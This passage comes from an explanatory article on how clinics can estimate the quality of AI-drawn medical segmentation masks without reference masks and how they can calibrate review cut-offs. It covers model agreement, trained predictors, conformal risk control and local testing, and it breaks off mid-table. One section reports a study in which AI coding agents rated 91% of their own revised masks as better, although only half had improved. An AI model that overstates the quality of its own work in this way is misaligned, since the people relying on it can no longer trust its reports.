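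A hospital that buys a finished product may not be able to use the first two. Qiu, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) point out in *QCResUNet* that dropout requires access to the network's design and internal weights, which clinics may not have. Altering the input only requires running the product again, so in principle it works with a closed system, as does comparing the product's masks with those of an unrelated public model.

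#### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement between models' masks is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. Models trained on the same faulty examples can reproduce the same fault, and their pairwise Dice will then be high.

Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *In search of truth*, compared six public models that outline anatomy on CT, using 18 chest scans from four patients in an American lung screening trial and no reference masks. For each structure, they used the voxels that all the models agreed on as a consensus mask and measured how closely each model's mask matched it. Dice scores were all above 0.95 for the lobes of the lungs, but ranged from near 0 to 0.95 for the vertebrae. Four of the six models sometimes merged neighbouring vertebrae, gave a vertebra the wrong number or attached part of one rib to another. All four were trained on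 the same public dataset, which is known to contain faulty vertebra labels. A fifth model was trained on that dataset after its developers had refined the labels, and it made no drastic vertebra errors on these scans.

This result still gives agreement methods some support. The four models with a common weakness made different mistakes on the same patient, so comparing them exposed the problem. A majority vote would have been riskier, because four of the six models had the weakness. Giebeler and colleagues also warn that an error common to all six would have looked like perfect agreement, and their study had no way of finding one.

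Zenk and colleagues, who had reference masks, show a case where this happened. Their five networks all outlined masses outside the kidneys and a region they labelled as an additional kidney. The networks agreed on the wrong region, so the score gave no warning. The patient came from the same collection of scans as the training cases, so this kind of failure can happen without an unfamiliar scanner or hospital.

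Differences in definition can cause the opposite mistake, a false alarm. In the comparison of public models, agreement on the heart was moderate because one model left out the large vessels that the others included. Without that model, the Dice scores rose above 0.95. A clinic comparing two products needs to check first that both draw the structure between the same landmarks, or it will routinely flag good masks.

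### Borrowing reference masks from other patients

Reverse classification accuracy uses patients who already have reference masks to judge the mask of one who doesn't. Robinson and colleagues used it to predict the Dice scores in the heart scan experiment described earlier. Their version has four steps:

1. Take a set of reference scans with masks that experts have approved. Robinson and colleagues used 100.
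2. Align each reference scan with the new patient's scan, first by matching the centres and then by stretching and bending it until the anatomy lines up.
3. Apply the same stretching and bending to the reference mask, which produces a rough outline of the new patient's heart.
4. Calculate the Dice score between each of the 100 rough outlines and the AI's mask. The highest of the 100 is the predicted quality score.

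At least one reference patient should be similar enough for a good AI mask to match that patient's outline closely, so a mask that matches none of them is probably poor. The "reverse" in the name comes from the original version, which worked in the other direction. It used the new mask to segment the reference scans and measured how well the results matched the reference outlines. Robinson and colleagues changed the direction so that they didn't have to distort the mask they were judging.

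The method can score masks from any product because it needs no knowledge of how the AI works, and it needs no examples of bad masks. But it assumes that the reference patients resemble the new one. If there are too few of them, even a good mask may have no match and score too low. Robinson and colleagues consider this error preferable to overestimating quality, though it sends more good masks to reviewers. Adding too many reference patients makes the alignments take too long.

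Robinson and colleagues first tested the method on 400 masks, which they made by running one segmentation program at four levels of quality on 100 scans from the same collection as the reference scans. The method sorted good masks from poor ones with 99% accuracy, using a Dice score of 0.70 as the dividing line. Accuracy was 95% on 4,805 UK Biobank scans, which had much thicker slices than the reference scans. On another 7,250 UK Biobank scans, which had no reference masks, the method's results agreed well with people's visual grades.

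The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because about 88% of the 4,805 masks were good. A program that called every mask good would have been 88% accurate without finding a single failure. The method missed a quarter of the poor masks, as the earlier table showed. Accuracy is a poor way to judge a failure detector when most masks are good, and it becomes more misleading as failures become rarer.

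The assumption fails most clearly for tumours. Healthy hearts have the same parts in roughly the same places, so it makes sense to bend one heart into the shape of another. A brain tumour can be anywhere and have almost any shape, and there may be nothing in the reference patients to align it with. Qiu and colleagues replaced the alignment step for tumours with a small network trained on each new mask, but the correlation between predicted and true Dice scores was still only 0.62, compared with 0.81 for hearts. Even for hearts, the predictions were off by 0.29 on average, so they were useful for ranking masks but were poor estimates of their actual quality.

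### Training a network to predict the score

Developers can also train a network to predict a mask's Dice score directly. They use many thousands of training examples, each containing a scan, a mask and the mask's true Dice score. The trained network can then predict scores for masks that have no reference.

The main difficulty in training a predictor of mask quality is finding enough bad masks. Modern segmentation networks make few, and a predictor trained mostly on good masks ends up giving everything a high score. In *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got bad masks by saving copies of a segmentation network at ten stages of its training. The masks ranged from terrible in the early copies to good in the later ones. Their predictor, SegAE, covers 142 structures on CT and scores a whole mask in 0.06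 seconds. It receives the name of the structure as text, because a mask that covers parts of two neighbouring vertebrae could be a bad attempt at either. Adding the name raised the correlation between its scores and the true Dice scores from 0.80 to 0.85, and further changes to the training brought it to 0.902.

The model behind that figure was trained on over four million examples, but each is a single slice with a mask, and the final set came from only 50 scans. The researchers set aside a fifth of the scans for testing, which would be about ten patients. The reference masks were also largely AI-generated, then screened by people. On a separate public dataset, where the researchers artificially shrank or enlarged the masks, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.78. They designed SegAE to find bad labels in large training datasets, where a few wrong scores do little harm.

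A correlation of 0.9 also says less about clinical use than one might expect, because it depends on how much the true scores vary. Suppose that a predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and don't depend on the quality of the mask. In a test set that runs from terrible to excellent, the true scores might have a standard deviation of 0.20. The correlation is then

0.20 / √(0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.89

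In a clinic where nearly all the masks are good, the standard deviation of the true scores might be 0.05. The same predictor with the same errors then has a correlation of 0.05 / √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.45. The average error, or better still the number of failures missed, is more useful to a clinic than the correlation.

Qiu and colleagues trained a predictor called QCResUNet on brain tumour masks. Some masks came from two types of segmentation network at many stages of training, and others were expert masks that they had deliberately distorted. They compared QCResUNet with reverse classification accuracy and with an uncertainty-based method, which used dropout to map the doubtful voxels and a statistical model to estimate a Dice score from the map.

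| Method | Brain tumours: correlation | Brain tumours: average error | Hearts: correlation | Hearts: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse classification accuracy | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty from dropout | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| QCResUNet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The trained predictor clearly performed best. It also did well on tumour masks from a third segmentation program that was not used in its training, although its correlation fell to 0.91 on scans from an outside hospital. But the test sets had equal numbers of masks in each tenth of the Dice scale, so about half the masks scored below 0.5, which few clinics would accept from a product they use. With an average error of 0.06, the predictor can separate a mask that scores 0.4 from one that scores 0.9, but the error is larger than the difference between 0.88 and 0.92.

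QCResUNet also marks the voxels it predicts to be wrong, which could save a reviewer time. For brain tumours, the predicted and true error regions overlapped with a Dice score of 0.77. The predictions were less reliable when the mask was already good and the only errors were thin strips along the edge. Qiu and colleagues consider these errors less important to correct. That is reasonable for measuring a tumour, but in radiotherapy a thin strip next to the target may be the most important error.

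### Rebuilding a plausible mask

The last approach is to generate a substitute for the missing reference. *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs* (Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues, 2025) presents nnQC, a program that does this with a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. The program first learns from expert masks what a normal mask of the organ looks like. For a new patient, it starts from random noise combined with the mask under test and removes the noise over 20 steps, guided by the scan and the slice's position in the body. The result should be the mask an expert would have drawn, and the program compares the AI's mask with it.

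A whole substitute mask lets the clinic calculate any measure, including the Hausdorff distance, without training a new predictor. Across 12 datasets, nnQC's estimates had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true Dice score and an average error of 0.12. The best earlier method in the comparison had a correlation of 0.77. When nnQC ranked the overall performance of several segmentation programs on heart scans, its order differed from the true one only where two programs were nearly equal.

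The correlations come from expert masks that the researchers damaged on purpose by shrinking or enlarging them, cutting holes in them and adding stray blobs. They argue that training on real errors from a single segmentation program would have taught nnQC to recognise only that program's typical errors. But this means the test shows how well nnQC detects the same types of damage it was trained to repair. Real failures can be subtler, such as a smooth, believable outline that stops two slices too early.

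The score can be too low or too high. If a patient's anatomy is unusual, perhaps after surgery, the program may rebuild a more typical organ and give a correct mask a low score. If the rebuilt mask follows the AI's mask too closely, it will repeat the AI's error and the score will be high. An earlier program of this type, which Marcianò and colleagues tested, turned one poor heart mask into a plausible-looking heart with no right ventricle. If the mask under test had also lacked the right ventricle, the two masks would have matched on that point. Marcianò and colleagues excluded tumours and blood vessels, which vary too much to have a normal shape, so nnQC can't yet judge target volumes. It also failed when one mask contained several organs, so it needs a separate model for each organ.

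### Comparing the methods with risk-coverage curves

Correlations and average errors make it hard to compare a method that predicts Dice scores with one that only puts masks in order. Zenk and colleagues recommend a risk-coverage curve, which shows how good the accepted masks are at every possible cut-off. Coverage is the share of masks that the clinic accepts without review:

coverage = accepted masks / all masks

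Risk is the average error of the accepted masks. Zenk and colleagues define the error of a mask as 1 minus its true Dice score. A clinic with a quality standard could instead count each failure as 1 and every other mask as 0, which would make the risk the failure rate among accepted masks. In the UK Biobank experiment, accepting every mask gives one point on the curve, with a coverage of 100% and a failure rate of 12.3%. Accepting only the 4,285 masks with a predicted score of at least 0.70 gives another, with a coverage of 89% and a failure rate of 3.4%.

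Suppose a clinic accepts masks in the order of their predicted scores, and five masks have true Dice scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40. One method ranks them perfectly. Another ranks the best mask first but the worst one second.

| Masks accepted | Coverage | Risk with perfect ranking | Risk with the worst mask ranked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
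| 3 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At full coverage both methods have the same risk, because the clinic accepts every mask. The area under the curve, here the average of the five risks, is 0.10 for the first method and 0.21 for the second. A random order would average 0.20, so one bad mask with a high score is enough to make the second method slightly worse than chance.

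The area rewards good masks as well as good ranking, so a method can't get the best score by attaching an excellent warning system to a poor segmentation network. But it averages over every cut-off, including many that no clinic would choose. Zenk and colleagues suggest that anyone with a fixed limit on risk should compare the methods at that limit.

The study used six datasets, five of them three-dimensional. In all but one of the six, some of the test scans differed from the training scans in a way a hospital might encounter.

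| Dataset | Test cases | What differed from the training scans |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, single slices | 1,565 | Artificial image defects in four-fifths of the cases |
| Brain tumours | 100 | More low-grade tumours |
| Hearts | 450 | Scanners from other manufacturers |
| Prostates | 92 | Other hospitals |
| Covid lung lesions | 109 | Other hospitals |
| Kidney tumours | 122 | Nothing |

Pairwise Dice from an ensemble of five networks was the best method overall, and its area was always close to that of a perfect ranking. Pairwise Dice from dropout was a close second, so it is a good choice for developers who can't train five networks. A trained predictor was often third but did worse on the Covid and prostate scans. For kidney tumours and Covid lesions, the gap in area between the ensemble and the average entropy of a single network was more than 0.1, which means the ensemble's accepted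 masks would have had a Dice score more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all cut-offs. Some of that gain comes from the ensemble producing better masks rather than from better detection of bad ones.

The benchmark doesn't establish why pairwise Dice works so well, but the earlier examples suggest an explanation. The Dice score ignores background that every model leaves out, so empty parts of the scan can't dilute a local error. It also adjusts for organ size, so large organs no longer look worse because they have more boundary. On unfamiliar scans, networks with different starting points often go wrong in different places. The ranking of the methods hardly changed when the researchers repeated the analysis with surface Dice, which suggests that pairwise Dice didn't win only because they had also measured the true error with Dice.

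Another approach is to measure how much a scan differs from the training scans and flag the unusual ones. One program that does this ranked first on most datasets at identifying scans from a different source, but it wasn't among the best at finding failed masks. These warnings are still useful, but they're a poor substitute for a quality score, because many scans from a new hospital are segmented well and some from a familiar hospital are segmented badly.

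Pairwise Dice did better than a trained predictor in Zenk and colleagues' benchmark, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that a trained predictor, QCResUNet, beat the alternatives by a wide margin. The two results don't really conflict, because neither team tested the other's best method. Qiu and colleagues compared QCResUNet with a different uncertainty method, and Zenk and colleagues used a simple predictor whose training masks weren't balanced between good and bad. Zenk and colleagues also tested only on masks that their segmentation networks really produced, and argue that artificial failures give weight to errors that would never occur in practice. This makes their evidence more relevant to a clinic, though it doesn't show that a well-trained predictor would do worse than pairwise Dice. Where a clinic can obtain several masks per scan, pairwise Dice is the sensible starting point. A trained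 predictor could be a useful second check, since it might catch errors on which all the models agree.

### Sorting patients is easier than choosing between revisions

Instead of sending a low-scoring mask to a person, a clinic might also let an AI system revise it until the predicted score is high enough. *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026) is the best evidence that revising masks this way is much harder than filtering them by score.

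In that experiment, AI coding agents spent an hour training the quality estimators described earlier, which ranked different patients' masks much better than competing revisions of the same mask. Of 38 masks that initially failed, with Dice scores below 0.5, the agents repaired 11 with their estimators and 10 without any estimator. They repaired 36 when the researchers gave them the true Dice score after each attempt. The agents could therefore draw better masks but couldn't identify them without the true score.

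Having the agents look at their masks didn't solve the problem either. In a larger part of the study, they viewed their own masks as images and rated them from 0 to 100. In the 2,107 cases where they changed a mask, they rated the new version higher 91% of the time, but the true Dice score rose in only 50%. Across patients, their ratings still had a rank correlation of 0.47 with true quality, so the ratings gave some indication of which cases were difficult.

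The main reason is probably that revisions of one mask differ less in quality than masks from different patients. Two patients' masks might have true scores of 0.50 and 0.90, while two revisions of one mask might score 0.85 and 0.87. If each prediction is independently off by about 0.05, the estimator will almost always rank the two patients' masks correctly, but it will pick the better revision only about 61% of the time. Repeated revision adds to the problem, because an agent that makes five versions and keeps the one with the highest predicted score will tend to keep one whose predicted score is too high.

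The estimator was trained for only an hour, and a specialist team could surely build a better one. But SegAE, QCResUNet and nnQC report results only across different cases, so their high correlations don't show that they could guide repairs. A person should still review a flagged mask that an AI system has revised until it passes, unless a separate test has shown that the score distinguishes better revisions from worse ones.

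Filtering has the same problem near the cut-off. A clinic whose quality standard is a Dice score of 0.50 needs to separate gross failures from reasonable masks, and several of these methods can do that. If the standard is 0.90 and most masks score between 0.85 and 0.95, the clinic has to detect differences about as small as those between revisions. A predicted score that is good enough to catch gross failures may therefore be nearly useless for enforcing the stricter standard.

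## Choosing the cut-off and testing it on local cases

To be safe, the cut-off needs to be higher than the quality standard, because predicted scores are inexact. If the standard is a Dice score of 0.80 and predictions are typically off by 0.06, many masks with a predicted score of 0.80 will fall below the standard. How much higher the cut-off needs to be depends on how often the software draws a bad mask that the scoring method rates highly. The clinic can only find that out by testing both on its own patients.

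### The procedure

1. Fix the quality standard for the structure and its use.
2. Fix the tolerated failure rate, and state whether it is a share of all masks or only of the accepted ones.
3. Collect a calibration set of local patients with reference masks, and run the segmentation software and the scoring method on them.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off that keeps unflagged failures in the calibration set within the limit. A lower cut-off means less review.
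5. Test that cut-off once on fresh patients. If it fails and the clinic changes it, the next test needs new patients.

Like the standard, the tolerated failure rate should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

The Royal College of Radiologists asks clinics to test contouring systems on local data that represent the patients they treat. Performance can vary considerably between institutions because scanning protocols, patients and clinical practice differ, according to an abstract in the congress book of the European radiotherapy society, ESTRO (2026). Consecutive patients are a better choice for calibration than a hand-picked set, which may contain too few difficult cases.

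The clinic should count failures by patient as well as by mask. Masks of the same patient tend to fail together, so 17 organs from one patient are weaker evidence than one organ from each of 17 patients. In *SCOUT*, Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) describe a system that finds tissue on microscope slides. They grouped slides by patient where they could, and counted a group as failed if any slide in it failed. A radiotherapy clinic could group each patient's organ masks the same way to get a failure rate per patient.

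Drawing the reference masks takes the most time. Contouring by hand took an average of 21.2 minutes per head and neck patient in the earlier example, so 200 patients would take about 71 hours. Skipping 400 reviews a year would save at most 60 hours. The clinic can avoid most of this work if it has kept contours that staff drew by hand before it bought the AI. Contours that staff corrected from an AI draft are less suitable because they stay close to the draft.

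Before calibrating, the clinic should also send every empty mask to a reviewer, whatever its score. In *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,968 masks from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, which a network had produced at four stages of its training. Of these, 1,167 were empty although the reference mask was not. Two filters accepted all of them. The definition of an error relied on the dose inside the mask. An empty mask has no dose figure, and the definition counted the missing figure as "no error". One filter seemed to spare reviewers 38% of the masks, but this fell to 9% once the researchers sent the empty ones to review.

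A stricter cut-off would not have solved the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers used deliberately altered masks, and the empty ones scored so well that any cut-off strict enough to flag them all also flagged every other mask. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) tested two models on 1,223 images that each contained a polyp, a growth in the bowel, so every empty mask from the main model was a failure. On the 975 images where both models outlined something, only 4.82% of the masks had a Dice score below 0.50.

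### Gain and risk

For the fourth step, Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026), in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, offer a simple algorithm, which estimates how many masks a clinic could leave unchecked at, say, a 5% failure rate. For a quality standard Q and a cut-off t, they define

gain(t) = P(predicted score ≥ t and true quality ≥ Q)

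risk(t) = P(predicted score ≥ t and true quality < Q)

Gain is the share of all masks that the clinic correctly accepts, and risk is the share that it wrongly accepts. Lowering the cut-off never reduces either. The best cut-off is therefore the one with the largest gain among those whose risk does not exceed a tolerance R.

Suppose there are 100 masks and R is 5%. The algorithm ranks the masks that fail the standard from highest to lowest predicted score and sets the cut-off at the fifth mask's score. If that score is 0.91, the clinic accepts every mask that scores 0.91 or more, including five that fail the standard.

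The algorithm then uses bootstrapping to estimate how far the gain might fall short in practice. It draws 100 masks at random from the same 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain at the chosen cut-off. It does this many times and reports the gain that 95% of the draws reach or exceed. This makes the claim about saved work cautious, but Rimez and colleagues calculate no such margin for the risk.

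One study trained networks to outline tumours in four public datasets, one of brain MRI and three of CT scans of the pancreas, lungs and abdomen. Three methods scored each mask by how closely several versions of it agreed with their average. The versions came from dropout, ten separately trained networks or eight altered copies of the scan. In a fourth method, the network reconstructed the scan and segmented the reconstruction, and the resulting mask was compared with the original one.

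With a standard of 0.70 and a tolerance of 3%, the cautious estimate of the gain was above 50% for brain tumours and much lower for the other datasets. For the pancreas, most combinations of network and scoring method had an estimated gain below the 3% tolerance, and the researchers call these combinations unsafe. If a filter wrongly accepts 3% of masks and correctly accepts fewer than 3%, more than half of the masks that skip review are failures.

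A filter can pass this test when barely half of its accepted masks are good, so passing is only a weak reason to use it. Raising the standard to 0.80 cut the gain for brain tumours to 40% or less, and the ranking of the scoring methods changed with both the standard and the tolerance. A clinic therefore can't assume that the best filter in a published comparison will also be the best at the clinic's own limits.

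### Failures among all masks and among accepted masks

In Rimez and colleagues' worked example for abdominal CT, the standard is a Dice score of 0.70, the tolerance is 5% and the cautious estimate of the gain is 27%. They describe the tolerance as less than 5% of "automated segmentations" having a Dice score below 0.70, but by their own definition the 5% is a share of all masks, including those that go to a reviewer. Out of 100 masks, the clinic would accept about 27 good ones and up to 5 failures, so the failure rate among accepted masks can reach 5/32, or about 16%.

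The two rates are related by

failure rate among accepted masks = failure rate over all masks / share of masks accepted

so the gap widens as a filter accepts fewer masks. The table adds two filters from earlier sections.

| Filter | Share accepted | Failure rate over all masks | Failure rate among accepted masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart masks (Robinson and colleagues) | 89% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Organs near brain tumours (Poel and colleagues) | 37% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
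| Abdominal CT (Rimez and colleagues) | 32% | up to 5% | up to 16% |

The filter for organs near brain tumours has a slightly higher failure rate among accepted masks than the filter for hearts, even though its failure rate over all masks is half as high.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) formally defines both rates and advises on choosing between them. The rate over all cases suits a user with a fixed limit on total harm, but a system can stay within that limit while accepting a few very risky cases. The rate among accepted cases suits a user who wants to accept only low-risk ones. A population study that can tolerate a certain number of bad masks in total could reasonably use the rate over all cases. In radiotherapy, the rate among accepted masks is the better choice because it describes the risk to a patient whose mask nobody checks. To keep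 that rate at 2% while accepting 32% of masks, a clinic would have to keep the rate over all masks at 0.64%.

### Limiting the failure rate over all masks

A cut-off that allowed 2% unflagged failures in the calibration set may allow more in the next patients. Conformal risk control corrects for this without assuming anything about how the segmentation network or the scoring method works. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) choose the least strict setting that satisfies

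n/(n + 1) × (average loss in the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases, B is the largest possible loss for one case and α is the tolerated rate. Here the loss is 1 for an unflagged failure and 0 for any other mask, so B is 1. If k calibration cases are unflagged failures, the average loss is k/n, and the condition becomes

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 calibration cases and a tolerance of 2%, k + 1 can be at most 0.02 × 201 = 4.02, so the clinic can allow at most 3 unflagged failures. Staff rank the failed masks by predicted score, highest first, and set the cut-off just above the fourth score. Rimez and colleagues' algorithm would set it exactly at the fourth score, so the two cut-offs are nearly identical.

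The extra 1 stands for the next patient. If the clinic already knew the true quality of that patient's mask, it could choose a cut-off that left at most 4 unflagged failures among all 201. Provided the new patient comes from the same mix as the others, each of the 201 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new mask is an unflagged failure would be at most 4/201, or just under 2%. Because the clinic doesn't know the new mask's quality, it assumes that mask is an unflagged failure and allows only 3 among the other 200.

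The method needs at least 49 cases to support a 2% claim. With 48 or fewer, 1/(n + 1) is above 0.02 even if there are no unflagged failures, so the clinic has to flag everything. Meeting this minimum doesn't make the set large enough to be useful, because with 49 cases a single highly rated failure can force the cut-off so high that the filter accepts very little. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, which applies the same method to regions within a mask, notes that no fixed number of cases is enough for every use. The number needed depends on the tolerance and on how many of the cases contain errors.

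The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets that the clinic might have collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to keep the share of polyp pixels that a network missed at or below 10%, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The missed share averaged 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits ended above 10%.

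*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a formula for this variation and recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. For the clinic with 200 cases and 3 unflagged failures, the formula gives a 43% chance that the true failure rate is above 2% and a 15% chance that it is above 3%. With 1,000 cases and the same tolerance, the chance that it is above 3% falls to about 2%.

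A clinic that uses only one calibration set may want more than a guarantee that holds on average. Tommasino and Rinaldi used Learn then Test, a method that keeps the failure rate within the tolerance with 95% confidence. It starts with a cut-off that flags everything and relaxes it step by step. At each step, it calculates the probability of seeing so few unflagged failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the tolerance. It stops when that probability exceeds 5% and keeps the previous cut-off. The table compares this guarantee with the average one.

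| Tolerated failure rate over all masks | Fewest cases, average guarantee | Unflagged failures allowed in 200 cases, average guarantee | Fewest cases, 95% confidence | Unflagged failures allowed in 200 cases, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 9 | 59 | 4 |
| 2% | 49 | 3 | 149 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 299 | not possible |

With a tolerance of 10%, Tommasino and Rinaldi's cut-off left unflagged failures in 6 of 128 calibration groups (4.7%). In new groups, it did so in 11 of 113 (9.7%). This was still within the limit, but a clinic that had reported the calibration result as its expected failure rate would have understated the rate by about half. Lowering the tolerance to 5% reduced the number of new groups with unflagged failures to 3 but increased the share of groups reviewers would have to open from 32% to 69%.

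Any such limit can be met even when the filter works badly for one group of patients. *A Gentle Introduction* gives the example of a method that is always right for 90% of the population and always wrong for the other 10%, so it is still right 90% of the time. Calibrating separately for each group, with enough cases in each, addresses this. Calibrating for each organ needn't require more patients, since the same 200 scans can supply a calibration set for every organ they show. Children or patients with metal implants would need calibration sets of their own. Even then, the guarantee depends on future patients resembling the calibration cases, so it can fail after a change of scanner or at another hospital.

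### Limiting the failure rate among accepted masks

Conformal risk control assumes that the loss never rises as the cut-off becomes stricter. Accepted failures as a share of all masks meet this condition, because a stricter cut-off can't add an accepted mask, but the failure rate among accepted masks can rise. For example, if a clinic accepts 100 masks and 2 are failures, the rate is 2%. If a stricter cut-off then flags 50 of the good masks and neither of the failures, the rate rises to 2/50, or 4%.

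Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise in this way, their method can miss its target by almost any amount. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces the difficulty to the denominator, because the number of accepted masks, unlike the fixed number of calibration cases, depends on chance and on the cut-off. Newer methods can avoid this problem. Bai and Jin control the expected failure rate among accepted cases directly, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the original guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those whose chosen setting depends little on any single case.

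A clinic can also use a much simpler method: fix the cut-off, then check a fresh batch of accepted masks. Because the cut-off no longer changes, the clinic only has to estimate the share of accepted masks that fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures among m accepted masks from different patients is (1 − p)^m. For p = 2% and m = 149, that chance is just under 5%. So if a clinic checks 149 accepted masks and finds no failures, it can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%. To show that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence, it needs 299 masks with no failures.

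| Failures found | Accepted masks needed for "below 5%" | For "below 2%" | For "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

The clinic has to choose one of these test sizes in advance. If it checks 149 masks, finds a failure and then extends the test to 236, it gives itself two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

These test sizes are also minimums, and a good filter can easily fail the smallest test. If the true failure rate is 1%, half the limit, the chance of finding no failures among 149 masks is 22%. A filter with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 74% of the time. A clinic that expects an occasional failure should plan a larger test that allows some failures.

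The number of patients is larger still, because only accepted masks count. If the filter accepts 60% of masks, a clinic needs about 250 fresh patients to get 149 accepted masks of one organ. The 200 calibration cases bring the total to about 450 patients, almost a year's work for a clinic that treats 500 a year. The clinic can save some effort by drawing references only for the accepted masks in the test, but then it won't learn how many good masks the filter flags.

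In their second experiment, Moon and colleagues followed the full sequence on a public set of radiotherapy plans. Using 40 patients, they chose a cut-off that caught at least 99% of the masks with a dose error, then fixed it and tested it once on 100 other patients. In that test it caught 921 of the 933 masks with a dose error, or 98.7%, just below the level it had reached on the first group. After the rule for empty masks, the filter accepted 1,034 masks, 12 of which had a dose error, a failure rate of 1.2%. Most of the masks were expert outlines that the researchers had shifted, shrunk, enlarged or cut, so the 1.2% does not show how often a real product's accepted masks would fail.

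### One limit for every image or one for each

All of these methods apply the same quality standard to every image of a structure. In *Difficulty Estimation for Image-Specific Medical Image Segmentation Quality Control*, Fournel, Bartoli and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unfair when some images are much harder than others. They used 7,740 CT slices with Covid lesions, which three radiologists had outlined, one of them twice. For each slice, they averaged the Dice scores between the main radiologist's outline and the other three. The average over all slices was 0.68, but agreement varied widely, with a score of 0.85 for one patient and 0.56 for another. The radiologists agreed least on lesions with a fragmented texture or a complicated outline.

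The researchers then trained a model to predict how closely the experts agreed on each slice, using the scan, the AI's mask and a map of the AI's uncertainty as inputs. They used the prediction as the standard for that slice. The predictions were off by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.100 when using 0.68 for every slice. For the two patients, the model predicted 0.82 and 0.60.

To compare the two approaches, the researchers gave each slice a simulated Dice score, drawn at random from a bell curve centered on 0.68. They counted the score as good if it was higher than the experts' actual agreement on that slice.

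| | Same standard for every slice | Predicted standard for each slice |
|---|---|---|
| Good slices accepted, of 3,734 | 2,846 | 3,274 |
| Bad slices accepted, of 4,006 | 1,048 | 506 |
| Failure rate over all slices | 13.5% | 6.5% |
| Failure rate among accepted slices | 26.9% | 13.4% |

Halving the failures while accepting more good slices is a large improvement, but the test makes both approaches look better than they would in practice. It assumes the clinic knows each mask's true Dice score, when the clinic would have only a prediction. The random scores were also unrelated to the slices, whereas a real network probably does worse on some kinds of slice than others.

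A reviewer of the paper objected that the model predicts disagreement between people, and that an AI system may struggle with different images than people do. Fournel and colleagues replied that they use expert agreement only as the level the AI's mask has to reach. That answers the objection, but this standard, like any based on expert disagreement, is most lenient where the experts are least sure. If an oncologist needs to know whether a lesion has grown and predicted agreement is low, it is better to send the image to a person than to lower the standard.

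Where a variable standard makes sense, a clinic can still calibrate it with the methods above. The clinic subtracts each image's predicted standard from the mask's predicted Dice score and chooses one cut-off for the difference.

### How much review two filters save

In *Automatic Assessment of AI-produced 3D Medical Image Segmentations of the Scapula*, Thoviste, Mabrouk and colleagues (2024) tested a filter for the shoulder blade masks that surgeons use to plan joint replacements. The researchers work for a company that makes planning software. A mask met their standard if experts had to add or remove no more than 1% of the bone's volume. The filter predicted the share experts would have to change, and its cut-off was also 1%. The researchers chose 50 test cases so that exactly half met the standard.

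| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 masks that needed review | 24 | 1 |
| 25 masks that met the standard | 9 | 16 |

The filter caught 24 of the 25 bad masks, a sensitivity of 96%, and accepted 16 of the 25 good ones, a specificity of 64%. Reviewers would have opened 33 of the 50 masks, so the filter would have avoided about a third of the reviews. One of the 17 accepted masks (6%) was bad. With so few masks, the true rate could be as high as 25% at 95% confidence.

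The failure was mild. Experts changed 1.1% of the bone, and the filter had predicted 0.92%. A cut-off of 0.9% would have flagged it. But if the researchers had lowered the cut-off for that reason, they would have turned the 50 cases into calibration data and needed new cases to test the new cut-off. They say the cut-off needs more tuning, on more data, before masks can go to surgeons unreviewed.

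The even split also makes the workload and the failure rate look higher than they would be with better masks. If only 10% of masks needed review and the filter's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 420 of every 1,000 masks. Of the 580 it accepted, 4 (0.7%) would be failures. Reviewers would still spend most of their time on good masks, because 324 of the 420 flagged would meet the standard.

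That burden is common in filters that catch most failures. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) reports a filter for hippocampus masks that caught 91.7% of failures. It flagged up to 35% of cases, and only 44.2% of the flagged masks were failures. An earlier study it cites flagged up to 48% of cases.

*Interactive Cascaded Network for Prostate Cancer Segmentation from Multimodality MRI* (Kou, Rey and colleagues, 2024) shows how the workload changes with the cut-off. One network outlines tumours on each MRI slice, and a second, called a rejection network, predicts the Dice score of each outline. If the predicted score is below the cut-off, a person draws a box around the tumour and a third network outlines it again within the box. The researchers tested this on two public datasets.

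| Cut-off (predicted Dice score) | Slices flagged, first dataset | Slices flagged, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
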